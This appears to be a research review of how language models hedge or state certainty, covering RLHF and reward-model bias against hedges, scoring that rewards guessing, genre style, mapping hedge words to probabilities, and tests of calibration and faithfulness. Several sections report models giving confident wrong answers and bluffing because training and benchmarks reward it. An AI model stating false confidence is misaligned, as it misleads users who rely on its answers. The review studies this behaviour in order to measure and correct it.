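Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a weakener and 25% for random guessing. The markers therefore carried some information, but the confident answers were still wrong almost half the time.

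To test how people react to such wording, the researchers showed 25 participants difficult questions about capital cities, together with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose to rely on the answer about 90% of the time after a strengthener or a plain statement, but only about 10% of the time after a weakener. Training that removes weakeners without adding strengtheners could therefore make a chatbot sound much more certain to its users.

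In a longer game, new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether the AI had been right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking up the answer. The table shows how often people in two groups made the right decision. In both groups, the AI misused its markers five times in the first 20 rounds and used them correctly in the other 30.

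| Early mistakes by the AI | Right decisions in the first 20 rounds | Right decisions in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five confident wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Five hedged right answers | 66% | 98% |

A third group, whose AI always used its markers correctly, made the right decision 97% of the time. Participants recovered from the AI's needless hedging but not from its false confidence, at least within 50 rounds. The groups were small, though, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

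To find the source of the overconfidence, Zhou and colleagues gave the same prompts to models from earlier stages of training. For GPT-3, they had a base model, a model tuned on example answers, and a model that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For LLaMA-2, they had only the base and finished chat models. The models without RLHF produced more weakeners than strengtheners, and the models with RLHF did the reverse.

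That suggests RLHF is the cause, but only the GPT-3 comparison separates its effect from that of tuning on example answers. OpenAI has published little about how it trained these models, so they may differ in other ways. Still, the direction of the change matches the jump in stated confidence that Proskurina and colleagues found after instruction tuning.

The base models preferred weakeners, even though strengtheners were more common in most of the public training datasets that Ulmer and colleagues searched. The only exception was Tülu 3, a post-training dataset. If base models simply reproduced the overall balance in such text, they should have preferred strengtheners. One possible reason they didn't is that the prompts put them in the role of someone answering a question, and in Stack Exchange answers, people used the sampled uncertainty phrases far more than the certainty phrases. A researcher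 could test this by having a base model state the same facts in an encyclopedia entry and in a forum answer.

Newer open models allow a cleaner comparison because their developers release a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each training stage. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used checkpoints from four training pipelines to measure how much more readily a model agrees with a user who sounds sure than with one who sounds unsure. The gap was between −4 and +5 in the base models, not clearly different from zero, and between +10 and +28 after post-training. This result concerns the user's confidence rather than the model's hedging, but counting hedges in the same checkpoints' answers would show at which stage they disappear.

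Counting hedges is not enough, because a model may keep using a word after it no longer affects what the model does next. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of markers such as "wait" in models' written reasoning, inserts the marker at every checkpoint and compares its effect with that of a neutral filler. The same test would work for hedges. If inserting "possibly" into a model's reasoning makes its answer more cautious and a filler word of similar length doesn't, the model is treating "possibly" as a sign of doubt.

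### A bias against hedged answers

In RLHF, the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, so a bias against hedging could come from the people or from the reward model.

In four datasets of paired answers, Zhou and colleagues found weakeners in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The annotators seem to have preferred plain wording and to have disliked doubt somewhat more than emphasis.

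These differences are small, and the comparison doesn't control for answer quality. Writers may hedge more when they know less, so annotators could have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse. One of the four datasets is also made up of synthetic pairs, so it is poor evidence of what people prefer.

The reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference. For questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings with strengtheners, and −1.86 for openings with weakeners.

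Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed the problem of quality by adding a hedge to an otherwise identical answer. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" in five reward models, including the one that led a major leaderboard. A good reward model that can tell right from wrong should rank the four possible answers in this order:

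right and direct ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five broke this rule for wrong answers by scoring the direct version above the hedged one. Hedging the right answer also reduced how often they ranked it above a wrong one, by 22.6% on average. Training a language model on these scores would reward it for dropping "I'm not entirely sure", whether or not its answer was right.

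Fein and colleagues largely corrected the bias without retraining. They recorded the reward model's internal activity for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then subtracted one average from the other to find a direction that represents hedging. They removed this direction before the model calculated its score. The corrected models scored hedged wording higher on questions where they had originally ranked the answers wrongly, and direct wording higher where they had ranked them correctly. The reward models evidently had some information about their own uncertainty, which the general bias against hedging had masked. Average accuracy on a standard test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

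They did not check whether language models inherit the bias, but the correction makes a test fairly easy to design. A researcher could train two copies of one model, one with the original reward model and the other with the corrected one, and count the hedges in their answers. Any difference beyond the normal variation between training runs would come from the reward model's treatment of hedges.

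That test could usefully include scientific hedges. A reward model might penalize "I'm not entirely sure", which bluntly admits ignorance, but not "the data suggest", which sounds careful and professional. If so, post-training could remove conversational hedges and leave scientific ones, making a chatbot sound more academic even though it had learned nothing new from academic text.

Language models that grade answers may have the same bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Llama-3-70B-Instruct preferred answers from the stronger of two GPT models in 58.6% of comparisons when neither used epistemic markers. When the researchers added markers to the stronger model's answers, the figure dropped to 22.8%. Developers who use model judges to choose training examples could therefore discard better answers because of their wording. This judge is an old model, and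 newer ones may behave differently.

### Scores that reward guessing

A reward that doesn't depend on style can still discourage a model from admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks do this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

If a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so even a 5% chance is worth taking. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that always guesses gets the higher score, so a developer who optimises for benchmarks will favour it.

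A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If each costs *k* points, a guess earns on average:

*p* − *k* × (1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

The argument explains bluffing better than it explains missing hedges. "Possibly 30 September" earns the same point as "30 September" if the date is right and the grader looks only at the date. The model loses the point if it refuses to answer or gives a vague answer such as "sometime in autumn". Right-or-wrong scoring therefore encourages a model to give a specific answer, but not to remove "possibly". Reward models that give hedged answers lower scores do encourage it to remove the word.

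OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause false statements. Kalai and colleagues trace the false statements to pretraining. They show that when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. So a model can make confident errors before any post-training, even if every sentence in its training text is true.

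### How well base models imitate human genres

If post-training overrides the conventions a model learned in pretraining, base models should imitate human genres better than tuned ones. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested this with 500 texts from a corpus of contemporary British English. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text and compared its continuation with the human author's next 1,500 words or so.

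They measured style on six scales that the linguist Douglas Biber developed from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. One runs from "involved" writing, as in a chatty letter, to "informational" writing, as in a report. People also vary their style within a text, so for each scale the researchers calculated:

shift = average difference between the human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the difference between the two human parts

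They combined the six shifts into one distance by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts, with an average shift about as large as the one between the two human parts. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well. The tuned version of Llama failed completely on some texts. Most models moved the writing from the involved end towards the informational end.

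Base models can therefore keep to the style of a genre, and tuning seems to weaken this ability. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the base models received only the text, whereas the tuned models were also told to continue it in the same style for at least 5,000 words. Instructions can affect style a lot in this test. With ChatGPT's long standard instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like several newer OpenAI models than like itself with the short instruction.

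The study also compared the completion and chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their fiction differed, but their press and academic texts were nearly the same on the first two scales. Milička and colleagues treat the completion version as a base model in this study, but their companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), states that it had also been instruction-tuned. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how tuning affects academic style.

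The scales don't measure hedging separately either. Frequent use of verbs such as "assume" and "believe" counts towards the involved end of the first scale, so a shift towards informational writing may mean fewer hedges like "I believe". But the shift could equally come from other changes, such as fewer second-person pronouns.

A researcher could test whether tuning flattens genre conventions by counting the same list of hedges in the academic texts and the fiction generated by each version of Llama 3.1. If it does, the gap in hedging between the two genres should be smaller in the tuned version. The generated texts are free to download and average 864,000 English tokens per model. Copyright prevents the release of the human originals, but researchers can still count hedges in them through a public search tool.

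### Models trained with explicit certainty markers

All of these comparisons use models whose pretraining text nobody controlled. *It's All Training* (September 2026) describes a family of small models trained only on generated text. Researchers from the company PleIAs and several universities generated nearly 80 billion tokens of it from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The models had no separate post-training, so this text is the only possible source of their habits.

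Much of the text consists of a question, a reasoning trace (a written-out line of thought) and an answer. The traces contain symbols for certainty, from a filled circle for "certain" to an empty one for "uncertain". The researchers worried that the models would learn to answer everything, so they made a refusal, a correction or a hedge the right response in about 20% of the examples for memorising facts.

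To test whether the symbols were related to accuracy, the researchers asked each model about 500 subjects from the training articles. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the answers into single facts and checked each against Wikipedia. The researchers then sorted the answers by whether the trace had more symbols for confidence or for uncertainty, and left out ties.

| Model size (parameters) | Factual precision, confident traces | Factual precision, uncertain traces | Difference in points |
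|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| 350 million | 35% | 25% | 10 |
| 600 million | 44% | 40% | 4 |
| 13 billion (1 billion active at a time) | 50% | 41% | 9 |

The symbols predicted precision in every model except the smallest. The effect didn't grow steadily with size, since the gap was largest in the 350-million model and rather small in the 600-million model. All four models also stated fewer facts after an uncertain trace. The three larger models stated about 15–20% fewer, and the smallest stated 10.6 instead of 11.7. The smallest model had learned to state fewer facts when uncertain, but the facts it did state were no less accurate than usual.

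These precision figures are close to the overall share of each model's facts that Wikipedia supported, counting unverifiable facts as failures. An uncertain trace may therefore lead to more claims that the article doesn't mention, not necessarily more false ones.

The largest model also declined to answer about 67% of questions on subjects absent from its training articles, compared with 20% for subjects in them. A web-trained model with the same number of active parameters declined only 7% of the questions on subjects absent from those articles. Its training data probably covered many of these subjects, so the questions weren't equally hard for both models.

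This is the best evidence so far that training text can teach a model to mark its doubt usefully. It doesn't show that the same is true of hedge words, because the symbols have one fixed purpose, whereas "may" can express doubt, precision or tact, and a model would have to learn from context which meaning applies. The symbols also appear in the reasoning, and the researchers did not measure whether final answers contained more hedges after reasoning marked as uncertain.

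The study also lacks a matched model trained on the same text without the symbols. The researchers trained a 600-million-parameter model without any reasoning traces, and its accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. But this removed all the reasoning along with the symbols, so the comparison doesn't isolate the symbols' effect.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of whether models learn hedging conventions from different genres. It would train matched models on the same facts, in articles and forum posts that differ only in their hedges:

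| Version | Articles | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| A | hedged | plain |
| B | plain | hedged |
| C | hedged | hedged |
| D | plain | plain |

Invented facts, such as the melting points of imaginary chemicals, would work best because the models couldn't have learned them elsewhere and the researcher could decide what is true. With real findings, removing a hedge can make a true sentence false. All four versions should have the same number of tokens, with neutral words replacing the missing hedges. Each version should have several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

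After training, the researcher would ask each model about the facts in the style of an article and in the style of a forum post. The main result would come from versions A and B:

effect of genre = [(article rate − forum rate in A) − (article rate − forum rate in B)] ÷ 2

For example, if A produces 30 hedges per 1,000 words in article style and 10 in forum style, and B produces 18 and 22, the effect is [(30 − 10) − (18 − 22)] ÷ 2, or 12 hedges per 1,000 words. If the hedges in the new text had no influence on the models, A and B would have the same gap between styles and the effect would be zero, even if both hedged more in articles for some other reason. Versions C and D would show how much the total number of hedges matters, apart from where they appear.

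Because all the models are trained on the same facts, the researcher could also check whether they answer equally well. A fifth version of the training text could hedge only the facts that it contradicts elsewhere, and a sixth could place the same number of hedges at random. If the fifth model hedged mostly on the contradicted facts, it would have learned when to hedge as well as how.

The models would need to be reasonably large, since the symbols for certainty didn't predict precision in the 56-million-parameter model. But they may not need to be trained from scratch. *It's All Training* trained its 600-million-parameter model on about 460 million more tokens of telecommunications text, and the model's accuracy on a test of that subject rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. A similar amount of altered text might be enough to change how an existing base model hedges.

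Finally, every version should go through the same post-training, once with an ordinary reward model and once with one corrected for its bias against hedges. If the difference between A and B remained only with the corrected reward model, the models would have learned each genre's conventions in pretraining and then lost them because of how the ordinary reward model scored their answers.

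## Converting hedge words into probabilities

A test of linguistic calibration compares words such as "likely" with the model's accuracy, which is a percentage. A researcher can check whether answers marked "likely" are right more often than answers marked "possible" without assigning a probability to either word. But to decide whether "likely" is too strong for answers that are right 60% of the time, the researcher has to give "likely" a probability.

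The probability assigned to a hedge word can come from an official scale, from human readers, or from the model's own usage. An official scale shows whether the model follows a published convention, and how readers interpret the words shows whether they would mislead people. The model's own usage shows only whether it uses a word consistently.

### The climate panel's two scales

Most scientific hedges have no published definition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, is an exception. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out seven terms for likelihood:

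| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely". Their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Authors should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know the probability.

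A separate scale expresses confidence in a finding, from "very low" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "very high". Authors base it on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the level of agreement within the evidence and among experts (low, medium or high). Confidence increases with both, but no formula connects them. According to the note, confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", so "medium confidence" doesn't mean 50%. For example, the panel's low confidence in long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones means that the support for such trends is weak, not that they are improbable.

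Other organisations define the same words differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% at NATO. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) gives 55–70% for British defence intelligence and 55–80% for the US National Intelligence Council. Researchers who use an official scale therefore also have to justify which organisation's scale they chose.

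### How readers understand the terms

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did when they also saw the corresponding numbers.

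Ho and colleagues used the American responses to build probability ranges that fit ordinary usage. They asked people what each term meant without a surrounding sentence. One method set the boundary between neighbouring terms where the distributions of people's best estimates crossed. A second method also used the lowest and highest values each person would accept.

| Term | IPCC | From best estimates | From estimates and limits |
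|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

The new ranges captured 41% to 50% of British and Australian readers' estimates, compared with 25% to 27% for the official ones. They still missed at least half. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites reviews that attribute this to differences between people, though each person is fairly consistent. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) therefore represents each phrase as a distribution rather than a single number. "Maybe" and "exactly equal probability" might both centre on 50%, but "maybe" covers a much wider range.

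The probability a hedge word conveys also depends on the subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. Some forecasters may regard even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche as high.

A number also leaves out part of what a phrase conveys. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, found that British readers put "unlikely" at 24% and "there is a small possibility" at 19%, on average, so a conversion table would give them nearly the same value. But 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

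### Numbers from people and models

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) asked 94 people and ten language models to read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and state the probability from Maria's point of view. Nobody could know whether the statement was true, so the answer had to come from the uncertainty phrase, in this case "likely". Across 14 phrases, seven of the ten models agreed with the human responses better than the average individual did. GPT-4's averages were within 4.6 points of the human averages, compared with 8.9 points for a typical person.

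The models did worse when they could assess whether the statement was true. Belem and colleagues repeated the test with easy trivia, half of it true and half false. A speaker's certainty should not depend on whether the speaker is right, but six of the better models gave numbers 7 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones. The gap was 49.5 points for "possible" and around 6 for "uncertain". With 400 further school science statements, the gap ranged from about 6 to 17 points in nine of the ten models.

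People showed a much smaller gap. The chance that a person's answer matched that of a randomly chosen participant fell by 0.9 percentage points when the statements were checkable, compared with an average fall of 4.3 points for the models. However, a researcher on the climate survey told FERN's source that people also let their opinions colour their readings.

When a model is used to score hedges, its scores can depend on whether the hedged answer is correct. For example, a grader given "It's possible that the capital of Australia is Sydney" may assign "possible" a low number because the answer is wrong. The model under test would then look better calibrated than it is. Replacing the answer with a neutral placeholder before scoring the phrase avoids this.

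Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to convert 11 phrases into probabilities. The phrases were not attached to any statement. They compared the results with human averages from 20 older studies. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did, but tended to give higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

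That difference depends heavily on the human benchmark. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined human ratings of 115 phrases from several studies and got 46.4% for "possible". By that benchmark, the models in the other study are only about 5 points too high. Human readings of "possible" split into two groups, one near zero and one near 50%, so an average such as 37% may describe few readers.

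Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models convert consistently in both directions. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were 4.5 points from the original number on average. Four small models were off by more than 26 points, worse than the 25-point error expected from answering 50 every time. A small model is therefore a poor choice for converting hedges.

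These tests don't show how a model uses the words in its own answers. A model can report that people take "likely" to mean about 65% and still write "likely" when it is right only 40% of the time. Because Petridis and colleagues left out the statements, their results don't show whether newer models' beliefs still influence the number.

### Recovering the confidence of climate experts

It is harder to judge how sure experts are when the text doesn't say. For *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 statements from the IPCC's sixth assessment, each with a confidence label from "low" to "very high". They removed the labels from 300 statements and asked three models available in June 2023 to supply them.

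GPT-4 did best, with 44.3% correct from instructions alone and 47.0% after four labelled examples. Three volunteers without scientific training scored 36.2%. Always answering "high" would have scored 33.3%, because a third of the test statements had that label.

To measure the direction of the errors, the researchers scored the labels from 0 to 3:

| Experts' label | Correct score | GPT-4 average, with examples | Volunteers' average |
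|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

GPT-4 overstated the experts' confidence at the lower two levels and understated it at the upper two. Lacombe and colleagues emphasise the overstatement, but part of it is unavoidable because any wrong answer on a "low" statement is too high, just as any wrong answer on a "very high" statement is too low. The overstatement at "medium" is better evidence of overconfidence, since those errors could have gone either way. Over all 300 statements, GPT-4 was on average only 0.08 of a level too high, compared with 0.68 for Cohere's Command-XL.

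The models may also have memorized some of the labels. When GPT-3.5 was given examples, its average score rose by 0.44 per level on the report published before its training cutoff, but by only 0.19 on the two published afterwards (with perfect answers, it would rise by 1). The reports cover different topics, which could explain some of the difference. All three have been public since 2022, so current models have probably been trained on them. A fair test would need statements from a newer assessment.

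ClimateX also does not measure how a model interprets "likely", because it uses the panel's confidence scale. Its labels should not be converted into percentages for a calibration test.

### A model's own usage

The third way to assign a number is to look at how often the model is right when it uses the phrase. Duan and colleagues gave models a list of phrases and told them to work some into their answers. They then fitted a score between 0 and 1 for each phrase by minimising this penalty over all the answers:

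penalty = −log *c* if the answer is right, or −log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong

Here *c* is the average score of the phrases in the answer. If every answer contained a single phrase, the best score for a phrase would be the share of answers using it that were right, so 60 right answers out of 100 would give 0.60. The table compares the human averages with the scores fitted to GPT-4o's answers to science questions.

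| Phrase | Human average | Fitted score for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The score of 0 for "likely" doesn't mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word. Answers could contain several phrases, so the scores depend on one another. The method also pulls the scores of similar phrases closer together to make those of rare phrases more stable. It seems to judge similarity by shared letters, which would make "likely" similar to "unlikely". Rescaling may also explain why the lowest score is exactly 0 and the highest exactly 1.

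Still, fitted scores can predict errors better than human averages do. On school maths problems, a right answer from GPT-4o scored higher than a wrong one only 41% of the time using human averages, which is worse than chance, and about 60% of the time using fitted scores.

If a researcher sets the probability for each hedge word to the model's accuracy when it uses that word, the two will match on those answers by construction, so the match can't show that the model is well calibrated. The researcher has to fit the probabilities on one set of questions and test them on another, preferably from a different subject. Liu and Cohan measured the model's intrinsic confidence behind each marker instead of its accuracy, and found it fairly stable within a task but less so across tasks. Even a perfectly stable mapping helps only readers who know it. If a model always uses "likely" for answers that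 are right 20% of the time, a program can correct for that, but most people will be misled.

### One hundred answers marked "likely"

Suppose that a model marks 100 answers as "likely" and 60 of them are right. The verdict depends on the mapping:

| Source | Meaning of "likely" | Verdict at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | 66–100% | overconfident by at least 6 points |
| Average human reading (Duan and colleagues) | 65.5% | overconfident by 5.5 points |
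| American readers' best estimates (Ho and colleagues) | 45–65% | well calibrated |
| NATO | 60–90% | just within the range |
| The model's own accuracy on these answers | 60% | well calibrated by construction |

The model fails under the panel's definition but passes under the range derived from ordinary readers' estimates. Its error is small when measured against the human average of 65.5%, and whether that error matters depends on how much the researcher allows.

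The official verdict could also be due to chance. The model got 60 of 100 answers right, so the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 50% to 69%, and its true accuracy could fall within the panel's range. Ruling out 66% would require about 260 answers at the same accuracy.

Now suppose 80 of the 100 answers are right. The interval runs from about 71% to 87%, entirely within the panel's official range for "likely", so the model passes the official test. Compared with the human average of 65.5%, the model is clearly underconfident, by 14.5 points. The official test can never show that a model uses "likely" too cautiously, because the range extends to 100%.

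Researchers should therefore choose the mapping based on the study's purpose, before seeing the results. The panel's scale suits a model that summarises climate reports, provided that its readers see the numbers too. For a public chatbot, it is better to use the probabilities that people like its users assign to each phrase, ideally collected with the same kind of question. Publishing the number of right and wrong answers for each phrase lets others apply a different mapping.

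Many scientific hedges have no mapping to a probability. Neither the panel's scale nor the 115 phrases that Duan and colleagues compiled include "suggests" or "indicates", which are among the most typical hedges in research articles. The longer list puts "may" at 49.5%, but this is based on only 27 ratings and does not apply when a writer uses "may" out of tact. Researchers studying scientific prose would have to collect new probability estimates from readers for whole sentences, such as "These results suggest that the drug lowers blood pressure", or only compare which hedges go with more accurate claims.

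## Testing whether a model's hedges track accuracy and confidence

Linguistic calibration, the match between hedges and accuracy, takes an answer key to check. Faithful expression, the match with the model's own confidence, takes only the model and enough patience to ask it the same question many times. Here are four answers to a question about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| Answer | When asked again | Wording fits accuracy | Wording fits confidence |
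|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | always Sydney | no | yes |
| "Possibly Sydney" | always Sydney | yes | no |
| "Canberra" | Canberra half the time, Sydney half the time | yes | no |
| "Possibly Canberra" | Canberra half the time, Sydney half the time | no | yes |

These cases were chosen because the standards give different results for them. In practice the standards agree more often, because models tend to be less consistent when they are wrong. But the remedies differ. A model that always answers "Sydney" needs to learn the correct capital, whereas one that gives varying answers but states "Canberra" without hedging needs to change its wording.

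### Scoring hedges as warnings

The usual score for the accuracy test is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose that a model gives ten answers:

| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 5 |

Pairing every wrong answer with every right one makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A pair scores 1 if only the wrong answer has a hedge, 0 if only the right answer has one, and ½ if both or neither do. There are 10 pairs of the first kind, 2 of the second and 12 ties, so:

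AUROC = (10 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 12 × ½) ÷ 24 = 0.67

A score of 1 means that the model hedged every wrong answer and no right ones. A score of 0.5 means that the hedges carry no information about errors, and a lower score means that they point the wrong way. When answers are simply hedged or not, there is a shortcut:

AUROC = ½ + (hedging rate on wrong answers − hedging rate on right answers) ÷ 2

A model can't improve this score by hedging everything, because both rates would rise together. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a similar case to separate calibration from discrimination. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

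AUROC penalizes models that seldom hedge. A model that hedged 20% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones would score only 0.60, even though every answer it hedged would be wrong. Studies should therefore also report the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers.

### Five models and 142 questions

In *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested the hedges that models produce without being asked. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any responses. They instructed five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, to answer 142 factual questions accurately and concisely.

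Each question came in two versions. One was complete, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?", and the other left out what the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions and guessed on the rest. The main results pool both versions:

| | All answers | Complete questions | Incomplete questions |
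|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 44% | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 24.7% | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 11.1% | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

(The overall error rate follows from the published percentages, and the last two AUROC values come from the shortcut above. For all answers the shortcut gives 0.57. The published 0.56 uses a three-level scale that also separates emphatic answers from plain ones.)

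The models hedged more often when they were wrong, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But the hedges were of little practical use, because 75.3% of wrong answers had none. Discarding every hedged answer would cut the error rate only from 44% to 40% and lose 11% of the right answers.

Answers to incomplete questions were also rarely marked as guesses. To answer "Of which tribe was this chief?", a model has to assume which chief is meant, yet only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context. Wrong answers to incomplete questions had slightly more hedges than wrong answers to complete ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

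The models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% of general ones, and the gap was between 21 and 25 percentage points in every model. Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions, because over half of the specialist ones came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to mislead models with common misconceptions. Fourteen questions, all from the MMLU benchmark, referred to answer options that the models never saw. Without those questions, the error rates were 54.5% for specialist questions and 28.6% for general ones.

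A study of scientific convention should also check whether hedging rose along with the errors on specialist questions. Sadi and colleagues don't give separate hedging rates for the two groups, but they released every response and label, so anyone can calculate them.

*MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on the physics and operation of MRI scanners, includes an analysis of hedging in 5,460 free-text answers from four models. In all four, hedging predicted wrong answers about as well as chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

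Models usually have more information about their errors than these scores suggest. Yona and colleagues review research that extracts numerical confidence from models, for example by measuring how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The AUROC of these confidence measures on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They have an advantage because a fine-grained number can separate answers that a yes-or-no hedge can't. Even so, 0.56 is far below 0.70, which suggests that models' wording leaves out much of what they could tell users about their reliability.

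### The re-scored hedge labels

The result depends on what Sadi and colleagues counted as a hedge. Two of them labelled the responses by hand on three levels. "Hedged" covered wording such as "I think" and "might", "qualified" covered both plain statements and words such as "likely" and "generally", and "assertive" covered words such as "definitely". An answer that began "It is likely" therefore counted as unhedged, though both word lists compared earlier include "likely". If any of the wrong answers contained words like this, the share with no hedge at all must be below 75.3%.

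The two raters first agreed on these labels with a kappa of only 0.498. As their plan allowed, they reread the definitions and scored the column again, and then agreed on all 359 answers that both had labelled (kappa 1.0). They probably settled on one rule for the unclear cases, which may or may not have been a good one.

Raters can agree closely and still share a mistake. In the same study, two raters judged which answers were correct with a kappa of 0.853, but both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers later moved 247 replies out of the right and wrong categories.

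Since the responses are public, the easiest check would be to relabel "likely", "generally" and similar words as hedges and recalculate the AUROC. If models use "likely" mostly in wrong answers, the score will rise. If they use it out of habit, whether or not the answer is right, the score will barely change or may even fall.

### Estimating confidence by asking again

The accuracy test leaves open whether the models had any doubt to express. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the test of faithfulness that later studies build on. For short factual questions, it works like this:

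1. Ask the question once and keep the answer.
2. Ask it 20 more times, with randomness turned on so that the answers can vary.
3. Have another model, the judge, count how many of the 20 contradict the original. "I think he was born in 1961" agrees with "1961", and "Probably 1955" contradicts it, whatever the hedges.
4. Have the judge rate the decisiveness of the original answer, which is the probability that a reader would give the claim from its wording alone.

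The scores are then:

intrinsic confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ 20)

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose 6 of the 20 answers give a different year, so the confidence is 0.70. If the original answer was "I think 1961" and the judge rates its decisiveness at 0.75, the faithfulness is 0.95. An unhedged "1961", with a decisiveness of 1, would have a faithfulness of 0.70. Neither faithfulness score depends on whether 1961 is correct.

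A model that is nearly always confident would get a high average faithfulness score by never hedging. To prevent this, the researchers sort answers into ten confidence bands and give each band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bands.

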